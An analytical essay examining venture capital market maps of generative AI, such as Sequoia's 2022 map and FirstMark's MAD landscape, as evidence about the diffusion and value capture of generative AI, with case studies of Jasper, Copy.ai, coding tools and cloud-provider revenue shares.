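# Venture capital market maps as evidence about how generative AI would diffuse

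## What a market map shows and what it leaves out

A market map is a chart that sorts the companies in a field into categories, usually by placing their logos in labelled boxes. Venture capital firms publish many of these maps. They use money raised from outside investors to buy shares in young companies, and they profit if a few of those companies become very valuable. From 2022 onward, many venture capital firms mapped generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, code or sound on request.

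Investors usually published the charts alongside essays and surveys in which they predicted which companies would grow, what would protect them from competitors and who would keep the money. Together the documents are a good record of what investors said between 2022 and 2024. It is harder to judge how far they were also evidence about diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology's use among people and organizations. That depends partly on how investors made the charts.

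### Who makes the maps, and how

*Awesome-AI-Market-Maps* (joylarkin, 2025), a list on GitHub, gathers more than 185 AI market maps and related lists from 2024 and 2025. Venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Bessemer made many of them. Others came from CB Insights and PitchBook, which sell data on private companies, and from individuals posting on LinkedIn. A later version of the list, Project Awesome's *Awesome AI Market Maps*, extends into 2026.

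Investors can compile a market map very quickly. Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, posted a map of generative AI on Twitter in October 2022 and asked the public for names to add. About a week later, on October 24, she posted a second version and thanked the "hundreds of folks" who had sent additions and edits, in a message reproduced in Data Phoenix's *Gen AI market map by Sequoia Capital venture investors*. An open call like this turns up companies a small team would miss, but it also favors those whose founders or friends follow a Sequoia partner on Twitter.

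Matt Turck, an investor at the venture firm FirstMark, works more slowly. He and his colleagues have published a landscape (his word for a market map) in most years since 2012, and since 2021 they have called it MAD, for machine learning, AI and data. Turck (2023) explains that each startup in that year's edition generally went into a single box, according to its core product or whatever it was best known for, while the big cloud providers and a few other large companies could appear in several. The team had previously favored companies that had already raised two or three large rounds of funding, but in 2023 it included many startups only a year or two old, because so much of generative AI was that young. Turck warned that venture capitalists are biased toward startups and that an American firm probably overrepresents American ones.

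Readers' comments under the post support his point, as several asked why a particular company was missing. One complained that Ab Initio, a data-processing firm that had grown gradually for more than 27 years, was missing from at least five boxes where it belonged. The commenter may well have had a stake in the company, but one would expect a venture capitalist to overlook an old firm that never needed venture money. FirstMark invited corrections before the 2025 edition too (Turck, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 MAD Landscape*).

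Mapmakers choose the boxes as well as the logos. Sequoia Capital sorted its first generative AI map by type of model, and the one it published with *Generative AI's Act Two* by what customers used the products for. In 2023 Turck deleted the box for security companies, explaining that he needed the space and that just about every one of the thousands of security startups now used machine learning. Anyone who took the boxes as a guide to where AI had spread would have wrongly concluded that it had not reached security.

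### One payment, three layers

Investors who argue about this market mostly disagree over who keeps how much of a customer's money. Suppose a law firm pays a startup $100 a month for software that drafts contracts. The startup belongs to the application layer, the companies and products that use a model to serve an end user. It has not trained its own model, so it pays another company $30 to process its requests. That company belongs to the model layer, the companies that train general-purpose models and sell or release them. The model company in turn pays $15 to rent computers from a cloud provider, whose data centers run on chips from a manufacturer such as Nvidia. Chips and cloud computing are the infrastructure layer.

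Of the $100, the startup has kept $70, the model company $15 and the infrastructure layer $15. These shares are called value capture. They are not yet profits, since the startup still has to pay its staff, including salespeople. They are also separate from diffusion. If the model company doubled its price and the law firm still paid $100, the startup would keep $40 instead of $70, but the same number of lawyers would be using AI.

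Whether the startup can keep its share depends on its moat, a lasting advantage that stops competitors from taking its customers or profits. Years of the law firm's own documents, stored and indexed inside the product, might be one. Without a moat, a rival can offer the same drafting for $60. The model company can start selling contract software itself, which is called vertical integration because one company then operates in more than one layer. An incumbent, a company established in the market before generative AI, can also add the feature to something the law firm already buys, as Microsoft could with a word processor. Concentration is the degree to which a few companies account for a market's sales, funding or usage. A market where a hundred law firms spread their business across twenty startups is less concentrated than one where ninety of the hundred buy from the same startup.

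Value capture is hard to determine even from a company's prospectus, and a market map contains no financial accounts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) draws on the prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.28 billion. Serving its customers cost $2.4 billion, about $15 of every $100 it received. Computing for research on future models cost another $9.7 billion, or about $60 of every $100. Anthropic depends on outside companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft for its computing power, so much of that money went to the infrastructure layer. Anthropic also says it earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. Dividing its revenue by the two costs above gives about $1.35, so the company is presumably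 counting differently.

### Four ways to read a logo

A reader may take a company's place on a market map to mean that the company exists, has investors, has customers, or makes a profit. The map directly shows only that the company exists, and even this needs some care because some logos on Turck's landscape stand for products or open-source projects, and a single large cloud provider may have many logos.

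A logo on a market map does not show whether a company has investors, customers or both, as two companies from the 2024 edition's essay illustrate. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had reached $200 million in revenue with about 40 staff and no outside investment, according to *Full Steam Ahead* (Turck, 2024), and Turck presumed that its profits were large. Inflection AI had raised $1.3 billion for a chatbot but had too few customers and folded quickly, with Microsoft taking on its team.

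Companies shown side by side on a chart have also raised very unequal amounts of money. Madrona, a Seattle venture firm, publishes a yearly list of private companies building AI applications and the tools behind them. Bishop (2026), in *Madrona's annual IA40 list shows an AI industry splitting in two*, reported that the 45 companies on the 2026 list had raised $410 billion, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and the data company Databricks had raised 92 percent of it. The other 42 had raised about $33 billion. A page of 45 equal-sized logos would not show this difference. A crowded category may also be receiving little new money. In 2024 Turck found very little new funding for data infrastructure, the older half of his landscape, although the vast majority of the companies there were still in business and on the chart.

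Turck expressed more doubt about the use of generative AI in his essay than in his chart. He wrote that much of what large companies spent on generative AI in 2023 had gone to trials or easy wins, and that consumer AI apps lost users at a high rate. Finding out which products people use requires a list compiled for that purpose. In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, Moore (2026) tries to identify which apps people actively use and, separately, which of them make money.

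Other lists combine evidence of sales with investors' expectations. *The AI 100* (2026), by the newsletter Newcomer and the venture firm Bessemer Venture Partners, ranks private companies on revenue, valuation and market share, as well as on factors such as people and culture. Newcomer and Bessemer called the method "part art, part science" and added tags to mark companies ranked on revenue. A high rank is better evidence of commercial weight than a box on a map, but readers still have to work out how much of it comes from sales and how much from investors' hopes.

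### Counting the logos

Turck's map is the one most likely to work as a measurement, because he and various colleagues have drawn it on roughly the same plan since 2012. The first edition had 139 logos, and later editions had 1,416 in 2023, 2,011 in 2024 and about 1,150 in 2025. If these counts were a census, the industry would have grown more than fourteenfold and then lost over two fifths of its members in a year and a half.

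The 2025 chart has fewer logos because FirstMark chose to include fewer, not because the field had collapsed. *Bubble and Build* (2025), the post that introduced the chart and credits Aman Kabeer as co-author, describes the cut as an "editorial decision" to make the chart readable amid an explosion of new companies and products. FirstMark also gave more space to the cloud giants and to leaders such as Nvidia and OpenAI, to reflect their market share and their hold on developers. The 2025 chart therefore carries some information about concentration, which the earlier ones mostly lacked, but it reflects FirstMark's judgement and has no stated scale.

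The earlier increase in listed companies is equally suspect. For the 2024 edition, Turck was deliberately "liberal" about including young startups, many of which had raised only a small first round. He also said that every company in the application layer now called itself an AI company, and that this had enlarged the right-hand side of the chart despite his team's filtering. The increase reflects a mix of new companies, looser selection and relabeled older companies, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

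Those figures also do not quite add up. Turck reported 578 new entrants in 2024, but the total rose by 595. Even if no company had left the map, 17 logos would be unexplained, and each departure would widen the gap. Perhaps some existing companies gained a second box, or some returned after dropping out of an earlier edition. The discrepancy matters less than the lack of a figure for removals, without which no one can tell how many companies failed, were sold or were dropped to make room.

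Additions and removals are better documented in the marketing-software trade's map. For chiefmartec's *2025 Marketing Technology Landscape Supergraphic* (2025), the compilers examined 11,133 candidates, accepted 2,489 and removed 1,211 products that had shut down or been acquired, 8.6 percent of the previous year's total. Chiefmartec's *2023 Marketing Technology Landscape Supergraphic* (2023) reported 689 removals. The total barely changed in chiefmartec's *2026 Marketing Technology Landscape Supergraphic* (2026).

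| Edition | Previous total | Added | Removed | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turck, 2024 | 1,416 | 578 | no figure given | 2,011 |
| chiefmartec, 2025 | 14,106 | 2,489 | 1,211 | 15,384 |
| chiefmartec, 2026 | 15,384 | 1,488 | 1,367 | 15,505 |

The figures add up in both chiefmartec rows. In 2026 the total grew by less than one percent, which hides the removal of almost 1,400 products and the addition of slightly more. Chiefmartec traced 51.7 percent of the removed products to the years 2010 to 2019, so most were not AI startups from the months after ChatGPT appeared. Acquisitions and shutdowns both count as removals, although an acquisition can be a success for the founders and a shutdown rarely is. Several marketing-software vendors sponsor the research. The counts also don't show how many marketers use any of the products.

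### What the publishers gain

Venture firms give maps away because maps bring in business. One purpose of a map, according to jamesin's *I built a website for venture market maps*, is an "inbound call to action", in which founders see that the firm is investing in their category and get in touch. Investors were publishing to attract deals before generative AI. Fortune's *VCs and entrepreneurial ego* (2013) described how investors' blogs had brought them deals by showing entrepreneurs that someone with money was thinking about the same subject. By then Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Battery Ventures had each hired a business or technology journalist to run or produce what they called content.

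Sequoia was open about its commercial interest in the field. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI*, the essay that set out the firm's first view of the field, closes with a "Call for Startups" that mentions investments the firm had already made in the area and gives two partners' email addresses. The companies on a map benefit too. The day after Huang posted her second version, the synthetic-voice company WellSaid Labs announced its inclusion on its website. In the announcement, *WellSaid Included in Sequoia Capital Generative AI Market Map*, Ramirez (2022) wrote that the industry pays attention when Sequoia's experts make a list. A company can use a place on an investor's map as a credential with customers and other investors, whatever the investor meant by it.

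Disclosure varies, sometimes within one firm. Turck's 2021 essay survives in a reprint, Public Gaming's *The 2021 machine learning, AI, and data landscape* (2021). In it, he told readers that he and his co-author were very active investors in the field, and he marked FirstMark's companies with an asterisk. In his 2023 post, he admitted the biases described above. Yet FirstMark's *Announcing the 2023 MAD (Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence & Data) Landscape* (2023) called the same chart "the definitive market map" of its subject.

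A venture firm that hopes to hear from founders has reason to draw a field as wide, busy and still open to newcomers. This interest affects which companies a map includes and the tone it takes, but it does not make the map false, since a firm that invented companies would soon look foolish. Investors can be franker in the essays that accompany their maps. In his 2024 essay, Turck predicted many more startup failures and wondered whether there were now too many AI market maps.

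### How to score a prediction

Many of the statements in these documents are too vague to be proved wrong. Turck wrote that many of the generative AI startups he added in 2023 were thin layers on top of OpenAI's GPT models and "may or may not be around in the next few years," a prediction that holds whatever happens. Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes a yearly survey of AI, holds himself to a stricter standard. He makes predictions each year and later grades them, as he notes in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). One was that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm, which would have been proved wrong if the purchase had gone through.

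Most investors did not write their claims to be graded, so a grader first has to date each claim and then, before looking at how things turned out, state what would count against it. Dating a claim takes care because firms revise their web pages. Sequoia's essay dates from 2022, but the online version invites founders to apply for a program in the fall of 2023. The later data used to grade a claim have to measure what it predicted. A large funding round cannot confirm a prediction about customers, and rising use cannot confirm one about profits. An investor that reports figures for its own companies has the same interest in the outcome as it had when it made the claim.

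In March 2024, Turck said that large companies would probably need three to five years to deploy generative AI, rather than one. On that estimate, they would finish between early 2027 and early 2029. The prediction would be wrong if most large companies had finished by the end of 2025, or if most were still running trials in 2030. Evidence from late 2026 can test only the first condition.

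## Sequoia's first generative AI map, autumn 2022

Sequoia partners Sonya Huang and Pat Grady published "Generative AI: A Creative New World" in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Huang's market map followed in October. The essay explained why the partners expected many new applications and what they thought would protect the best ones. In a postscript, they said they had used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to produce whole paragraphs of the text and to brainstorm uses for generative AI, so some of the forecasts may have come from its output.

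Investors were already rushing in the week the map came out, and Newcomer (2022) described a "sudden stampede" in *Generative AI Startups Are Burning White Hot*. That same week, the investment firm Coatue issued a white paper, and the investor Elad Gil argued that startups would take a bigger share of the value from AI than they had before.

### From cheap models to many applications

Huang and Grady divided the history of AI into four waves. Until about 2015, researchers worked with small models, which could flag fraud or predict a delivery time but could not write well. Google researchers then designed the transformer, a type of neural network that trains faster because many processors can share the work, and companies raced to build bigger models. Sequoia Capital said that training computation grew a millionfold between 2015 and 2020. The results were impressive, but few outside developers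 could get access to the models or afford to run them.

In the third wave, which Sequoia dated from 2022, those obstacles began to disappear. New techniques cut the cost of training and running a model, and laboratories opened their private trials to everyone or released models as open source, free for anyone to download and modify. This led to the fourth wave. With the "platform layer solidifying" and access "trending to free and open source," developers could rely on existing models and concentrate on products. Huang and Grady compared this period to the early years of the smartphone, when features such as GPS made new kinds of app possible and a few of those apps became enormous.

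Sequoia had some evidence that generative AI was getting easier to build with. *Vertical Snapshot* (Burke and Javaheri 2023), a report for the data company PitchBook, lists three open releases from the spring and summer of 2022. Meta let researchers use its OPT language model, a French-led project released BLOOM, which was slightly larger than GPT-3, and Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion. The report also estimates that a training run cost around $10 million for GPT-3 and around $600,000 for Stable Diffusion. That comparison exaggerates the fall in costs, since one model produces text and the other pictures, but developers did find it much easier to start building.

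The claim that the platform was "solidifying" was a weak point in the argument. A solid platform stays roughly the same while other people build on it, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and both could do work that startups had been charging for. Free access to models also helps every rival equally, and the best models did not become free, as Anthropic's sales in 2026 show.

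Huang and Grady's essay made a much better case that generative AI would spread than that AI companies would capture the value it created. They wrote that generative AI could make billions of workers at least 10 percent more efficient or creative, and so had the potential to create trillions of dollars of economic value, with "commensurate market cap," meaning company valuations to match. Even if the 10 percent is right, AI companies' valuations need not rise. If a copywriter does a tenth more work with a free tool, she or her employer keeps the value she adds.

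### The usage-data loop

The partners described the first wave of products as "somewhat gimmicky and thin" and compared it to the first iPhone apps. They argued that companies could overcome this weakness by using the data that heavy use produces to improve their models, which would attract more people and so generate more data.

When a marketer picks one of five headlines suggested by a tool and changes two words, the company that makes the tool learns which headline she preferred and how she would improve it, at no extra cost. With many thousands of such choices, it can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Sequoia also expected that a model fine-tuned for one job could be smaller and cheaper to run. Huang and Grady pictured the application as a "little brain" on top of the "big brain" of a general model.

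Other analysts had similar views. In *Jasper*, a late-2022 profile for the private-company research service Sacra, Kaul expected user feedback to entrench the two leading copywriting startups. He compared this to how Google used data on searchers' behavior to improve its results after its original ranking method became a commodity. Burke and Javaheri included a "user feedback mechanism" in their diagram of the technology and listed proprietary data as one of the keys to startups' success.

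The loop works as a moat, though, only if a company improves its product faster than general models improve. Suppose marketers would use 60 of every 100 headlines from a general model and 75 from a startup's fine-tuned version. Then a new general model produces 85 usable headlines with no fine-tuning. The startup can fine-tune the new model and perhaps reach 88, but a rival that opened last week can start at 85, and few customers will pay much extra for three more usable headlines per 100.

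Scale Venture Partners raised this doubt before GPT-4 existed. In the essay introducing its own index of nearly 200 generative AI companies, the firm asked, but did not answer, whether fine-tuning for one field would give startups enough of an advantage once models like GPT-4 "inevitably become a whole lot more powerful." By September 2023, Sequoia Capital had conceded that data moats were "on shaky ground."

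Companies have since returned to training models on their own users' behavior. *Vertical AI Models and Post-Training on Usage Data*, a set of personal notes, lists Pinterest, Airbnb, Notion, Cursor and Intercom among those that found it better, cheaper or faster to do this with open models than to pay for a general one. The notes contrast this with BloombergGPT, a finance model trained on financial text that general models soon outperformed. Sequoia's *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models* also advises companies to build models that incorporate their own expertise. Much of this comes from people who sell such products, including Intercom's chief product officer, and the notes are secondhand. If the notes are right, Huang and Grady correctly described how a company could improve a product with usage data. Showing that customers stay because of it would require retention figures.

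### Specialists, plugins and replacements

Huang and Grady expected the winners to go into particular fields such as code, design or gaming "rather than trying to be everything to everyone." They saw room for writing assistants that specialized in one kind of work, such as legal contracts or screenwriting. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, is a good example. *AI writing goes enterprise*, Asplund's survey for Sacra after a poor 2023 for writing tools, put Harvey's run-rate revenue at about $15 million, growing 200 percent a year. By March 2026 Fortune put the company's valuation at $11 billion. The valuation reflects investors' hopes, but the earlier sales figure shows that a specialist could find paying customers. However, the biggest success of the period was ChatGPT, a general-purpose product.

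The partners also predicted how new companies would reach users. A new company needs users to improve its model and a good model to attract users. It could get its first users by starting as a plugin for software people already used, such as a code editor or Photoshop. Later it would try to replace that software with a product designed around AI. Jasper, the larger of the copywriting startups, had a similar plan. Kaul reported that Jasper expected 95 percent of future usage to happen inside other applications, and it had built a Chrome extension as a first step.

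ChatGPT skipped the plugin stage by launching as a separate website, and it reached 100 million monthly users in about six weeks, according to Sequoia Capital. Plugin makers, meanwhile, faced competition from the products that hosted their plugins. Notion, Grammarly, Microsoft Word and Google Docs all added writing tools, as Asplund noted, so their users no longer had to install anything. Huang and Grady gave no deadline for the replacement of incumbents, so nobody can yet say that prediction was wrong.

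### The capability chart

The essay included a chart of how far each kind of model would progress and when. Sequoia cautioned that everything from 2025 onward was "just a guess." The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) summarized the chart as predicting that by 2030, AI for code, language and images would largely replace human labor or comprehensively complement it. Those outcomes would affect workers very differently, and a forecast that allows either is hard to prove wrong.

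Sequoia was more specific in 2023, when it recalled having expected to wait nearly a decade, or until the early 2030s, for intern-level code, Hollywood-quality video and speech that didn't sound mechanical. By then it thought that forecast had been too slow. The table compares the expectations from the essay and from the later account with what happened.

| Type of output | Expected in autumn 2022 | In 2023 | Later evidence |
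|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Longer and better pieces, with tuning for particular fields | GPT-4 could take in roughly 24,000 words at once | Readers preferred specially trained AI to expert writers (2025) |
| Code | Higher productivity soon, intern-level work in nearly a decade | Sequoia judged that intern-level work had arrived | Agents work across whole codebases (2024–2025) |
| Images | Drafts, prototypes and some finished pictures | Business illustrations still often unusable | Professional-grade pictures (2025) |
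| Video | Hollywood quality in nearly a decade | Sequoia judged that it had arrived | Cinematic clips with matching sound (2026) |
| 3D and games | Scenes made from plain language "a long way off" | Improving quickly | Game-ready objects and explorable worlds (2025) |

The evidence on text comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), an experiment that compared AI with writers trained in master's programs in creative writing. Earlier research had found that AI could not match professionals at literary prose through prompting alone, so the extra training on books mattered, which helps Sequoia's case for fine-tuning. However, the AI and the writers both worked from detailed instructions about content, so the comparison tested their prose more than their ability to invent a story.

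In 2023 the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz published an AI-generated picture of a rabbit on a fire truck. Tunguz (2025) returned to the idea in *Rabbits on Firetrucks Redux* and concluded that image generators had gone from unusable to professional-grade in two years. His conclusion rests on his own judgment of one subject, and he invests in startups.

Programming changed the most. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes the progression from tools that completed a programmer's line to agents that work on a program's full repository of files without moment-to-moment direction. Those agents appeared in 2024 and 2025, and they do far more than the intern-level work Sequoia had expected around 2031.

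Sequoia's revised view fits video less well. In 2023 the firm pointed to a film festival run by the video startup Runway as a sign that "the future has arrived." But *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in a version updated to March 2026, places the leap from short, visually inconsistent clips to cinematic quality in 2025 and 2026. If that is right, Sequoia's first forecast was several years too late and its correction about two years too early. Newer systems still had limits in March 2026. The survey gives a maximum length of 25 seconds for OpenAI's Sora 2, so a 90-minute film would take at least 216 clips, and faces and hands could still change between them.

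The partners' most distant hope was for games. Dreaming "multiple decades out," they imagined "Roblox-like gaming experiences," after the online platform where users build and play each other's games. The Decoder reported that David Holz, the head of Midjourney, guessed consoles might generate whole game worlds sooner, within ten years. Three years later, *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025) listed tools that turned a text prompt into a textured, game-ready object, as well as Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive 3D world from one prompt.

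A game needs a world that stays consistent as well as one a player can walk around in. If a player opens a door and leaves the room, the door should still be open an hour later, and a key that worked once should work again. Roblox (2026) said that video world models lacked this kind of long-term state and predictable progression, so it was joining them to a conventional game engine, which keeps track of the rules. Roblox sells the use of such an engine and therefore has an interest in saying that one is necessary. Even so, Roblox had featured in Sequoia's daydream, and within four years it was trying to build what Sequoia had placed decades away.

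### Following the companies

Models improved faster than Sequoia had expected, but that did not determine what would happen to the companies built on them. Those companies are easier to follow from the September essay, which has a fixed list in its text, than from Huang's October map. The map's list was longer, but it was published as an image and soon changed.

This count includes every private company whose generative model or product the essay names as already available. Seven companies qualify. GitHub does not, because Microsoft already owned it, and neither do Figma, Photoshop and Discord, which the partners mentioned only as places to use other companies' tools. Each company has one of five outcomes: independent and growing; much reduced; bought or stripped of staff; closed; or unclassified. The first four each require a record from 2026.

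| Company | Product in the essay | Latest record | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | 2026: one of the three best-funded companies on Madrona's list | Independent and growing, judged by funding |
| Midjourney | Image generator | 2024: $200 million in revenue | Unclassified |
| Jasper | Copywriting | 2023: flat or falling revenue, turning to large companies | Unclassified |
| Copy.ai | Copywriting | 2023: flat or falling revenue, then a relaunch for sales teams | Unclassified |
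| Runway | Video editing | 2023: a new video model and a film festival | Unclassified |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion | Late 2022: valued at about $1 billion | Unclassified |
| Mem | Note-taking | 2022: the essay itself | Unclassified |

One company in seven therefore has a known outcome. Any of the other six may have grown, found a buyer or shut down since its last entry, so the table is not enough to calculate a survival rate. Even a complete count would probably overstate survival in the wider field, because the partners picked well-known examples.

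OpenAI and Midjourney, which had the strongest early sales, made their own models. Jasper and Copy.ai paid to use other companies' models, and both ran into trouble within months. Four companies are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern they suggest is the opposite of what one would expect if models were becoming cheap, settled infrastructure for the real businesses built on them.

### Jasper, Copy.ai and the $20 chatbot

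Sequoia put copywriting first in its list of promising applications, and its reasoning was good. Marketing copy is short and follows set styles, and the teams that write it are short of time and money. By November 2022, Jasper had about $72 million of run-rate revenue and Copy.ai about $10 million, according to Asplund. Many early customers were freelancers whose first language was not English. They used the tools to write English copy and sold it at a markup on websites such as Upwork and Fiverr. Small businesses became customers later.

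Both startups offered templates for jobs such as product descriptions and social media posts, sent users' requests to GPT-3, and paid OpenAI for the text it generated. Kaul put their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 60 percent. On revenue of $72 million, that would have left Jasper about $43 million a year for staff, advertising and other expenses.

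Jasper's growth was probably slowing even before ChatGPT. Kaul wrote that it reached $42.5 million of run-rate revenue in its first twelve months, growing 30 percent a month. Asplund's figure of $72 million was 70 percent higher. If that rise took about a year, monthly growth had dropped to between 4 and 5 percent. Companies usually slow as they get larger, but Jasper was also in a crowded market. More than 50 text and image startups had launched in 18 months, all renting models from the same few suppliers.

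Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write marketing copy and much else. Customers dropped subscriptions costing about $50 a month for the free chatbot or its $20 premium version. Jasper and Copy.ai could not easily have matched those prices. At a 60 percent gross margin, a $50 subscription cost about $20 to serve, so charging $20 would have left nothing for staff. OpenAI could afford the change much better. It had been receiving at most about $20 in fees from each $50 subscription, and a customer who switched to the premium chatbot paid it $20 directly and saved $30.

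The demand Sequoia had predicted was real, and it lasted. More people could now afford to have a machine draft their copy, while the companies that had introduced many of them to the idea lost sales. The usage-data loop gave these companies little visible protection. Jasper and Copy.ai had a head start and a large store of feedback, but a free general model was good enough for many of their customers.

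Both companies turned to larger businesses, which tend to keep a subscription for longer. GPT-4 helped because it could handle more text and reason through longer tasks. Copy.ai relaunched as a platform for sales teams that would research a potential customer, write a series of emails and send them to the client's sales database. Asplund thought the shift would be easier for startups valued under $1 billion. That favored Copy.ai, which had raised only $14 million, over Jasper, which investors had valued at $1.5 billion.

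### Why code went differently

Code generation, listed a few lines below copywriting, looked similar to it in 2022. The leading product, GitHub Copilot, ran on an OpenAI model and offered first drafts for a person to correct, as the copywriting products did. Sequoia reported that Copilot was generating nearly 40 percent of the code in projects where programmers had installed it. Although ChatGPT could also write code, code generation avoided the collapse seen in copywriting and became the largest category of spending on AI applications. At Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025), an event for founders and researchers, Huang said coding had reached "screaming product-market fit," investors' phrase for a product that customers badly want.

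One likely reason is that programmers had much more work to hand over as models improved. A better model made Jasper's product descriptions somewhat better, but a chatbot could soon write an acceptable one too. In programming, better models could go from finishing a line to changing many files at once. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Trillion Dollar AI Software Development Stack* describes background agents that work for long periods without user interaction. These agents need access to the codebase and to a programmer's tools, which gives an application company something to build. An agent can also partly check the quality of a program by running it to see whether it fails, while a sales email has no equivalent test.

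Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues predicted in *Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated* (Andreessen Horowitz, November 2022) that AI would replace artists long before it replaced programmers. They compared image generators with coding tools and concluded that difficult creative work was easier to automate than fairly simple programming. But professional-grade AI pictures and agents that could work across a whole codebase arrived at about the same time. In March 2023, Burke and Javaheri still expected the largest market to be natural-language interfaces, mainly for customer service and sales.

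Huang and Grady were right to list code and to expect its effects soon. But they did not rate it above copywriting, and the product they cited as proof belonged to Microsoft. A founder or investor who followed the essay's advice in 2022 would have found Jasper and Copy.ai just as promising as coding startups.

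## Early 2023 arguments about profits and moats

In January 2023, at least three kinds of generative AI product were each selling at a rate of more than $100 million a year: image generation, copywriting and code writing. Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023) reported this in *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, an essay for Andreessen Horowitz about which companies would keep the money. They had spent a year meeting founders and managers, and named a few well-known companies in each layer of the market, but they wrote that this was "not a market map, but a framework to analyze the market."

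Andreessen Horowitz's "Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?" (January 2023) concluded that the companies creating most of the value, by training models and building products on them, had not kept most of it, and that the biggest winners so far were the companies that supplied the computing power.

### The case for each layer

Investors had long believed that a large independent software company needed to own the relationship with the customer. Bornstein and colleagues were not sure this would be enough. Application companies were growing very fast, but their gross margins were often only 50 to 60 percent, mainly because they paid for computing each time someone used the product. A few had margins as high as 90 percent. Many products also resembled each other because they ran on similar models, and retention was starting to fall. Bornstein and colleagues gave no retention figures, so the size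 of the decline is unclear.

They expected margins to improve as model companies competed on price, and retention to improve as "AI tourists" lost interest and left. But lower model prices would help every application company equally, so one without a moat would probably have to pass the savings on to its customers. Retention was still "all over the place" sixteen months later, according to Bornstein in Appenzeller, Bornstein and Harris (2024), *Open Models and Maturation*. He described growth as a "sawtooth," fast after each big announcement and then flat.

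Model companies had invented the technology but sold little of it. The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, and by August 2023 it reported that the company was on pace for more than $1 billion over the next year. Bornstein and colleagues had allowed for such growth but saw reasons for caution. Anyone could host an open-source model without having paid to train it, and companies such as Anthropic and Cohere were catching up with OpenAI using similar data and designs. Many model companies also depended on a few large customers, who might start training models themselves.

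The infrastructure layer looked much safer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent more than $100 billion a year on capital investment, and Nvidia had sold $3.8 billion of data center chips in one quarter. Chips were so scarce that one provider reported that the list price of Nvidia's A100 was higher than at launch. The authors called this layer "lucrative, durable, and seemingly defensible," but they noted that an Nvidia chip is the same in every cloud and that customers can move most AI work between clouds fairly easily.

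### Following the money to the clouds

Bornstein and colleagues estimated that application companies spent 20 to 40 percent of revenue on running models and tuning them for particular customers. Some of that money went directly to cloud providers, and the rest went to model companies, which spent about half their own revenue on cloud computing. The authors therefore guessed that 10 to 20 percent of all generative AI revenue went to cloud providers.

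That range is right only if every payment goes through a model company. Suppose an application company takes in $100 and spends $20 on models, paying $10 directly to a cloud provider and $10 to a model company. If the model company spends $5 of that with the cloud provider, the cloud provider receives $15 in total.

| How application companies pay | Clouds' share if they spend 20% of revenue | Clouds' share if they spend 40% |
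|---|---|---|
| All through model companies | 10% | 20% |
| Half through model companies, half directly to clouds | 15% | 30% |
| All directly to clouds | 20% | 40% |

The higher column is probably more accurate for a typical application company. A gross margin of 50 to 60 percent means direct costs of 40 to 50 percent of revenue, and the authors said that the cost of running models accounted for most of the difference between these companies and more profitable ones.

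The "about half" for model companies was also a rough estimate, and later accounts show that the share can vary widely. Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion. Quartz (2026) put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for the cost of that revenue at $6.05 billion, or 46 percent of revenue. According to prospectus figures that Kahn reported, Anthropic spent only about 15 percent of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026.

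No plausible version of this arithmetic gives infrastructure more than half of customers' money. Yet Bornstein and colleagues wrote that infrastructure companies were "capturing the majority of dollars flowing through the stack." A majority requires also counting the money that investors gave to startups training their own models. They said most of that money went to cloud providers, up to 80 to 90 percent in early rounds.

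At the middle of each range, cloud providers receive 15 percent of customers' money and 85 percent of what investors put into training companies. If customers and investors each spend $100, cloud providers get $15 and $85, which is half of the $200 total. They therefore get a majority only if investors spend more than customers, in which case more than 85 percent of their income comes from investors. The break-even point is investors spending a third more than customers at the low end of both ranges, and three quarters as much as customers at the high end.

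Investors may well have been spending that much. EMARKETER's *Generative AI funding exploded over the past 2 years* cites PitchBook's count of $1.4 billion in American venture funding in 2022, and Science & Enterprise gives CB Insights' worldwide figure of $2.65 billion. Both totals are rough guides, since startups do not spend all their money in the year they raise it and some of these companies trained no models.

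OpenAI's own budget is better evidence. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) drew on company documents that projected just under $30 million of revenue for 2022. OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other operations. Computing and data made up about 76 percent of this spending, close to the range in the Andreessen Horowitz essay. Revenue could have covered only 7 percent of the computing and data spending, which also exceeded the $300 million in annual revenue that the three leading product categories were known to have passed.

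Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also rented it computers and so got back part of what it had invested. Large technology companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year training their own models. Infrastructure was receiving a great deal of money, but mostly from people betting on future products. If investors had lost interest, infrastructure's share would have dropped sharply, even if just as many people were using AI.

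### Similar ingredients, weak moats?

Bornstein and colleagues saw no "systemic moats" in generative AI. It was hard to see how any company could stay ahead when its competitors had access to the same inputs. Applications used similar models, model companies trained similar designs on similar data, cloud providers ran the same chips, and even chip companies used the same factories.

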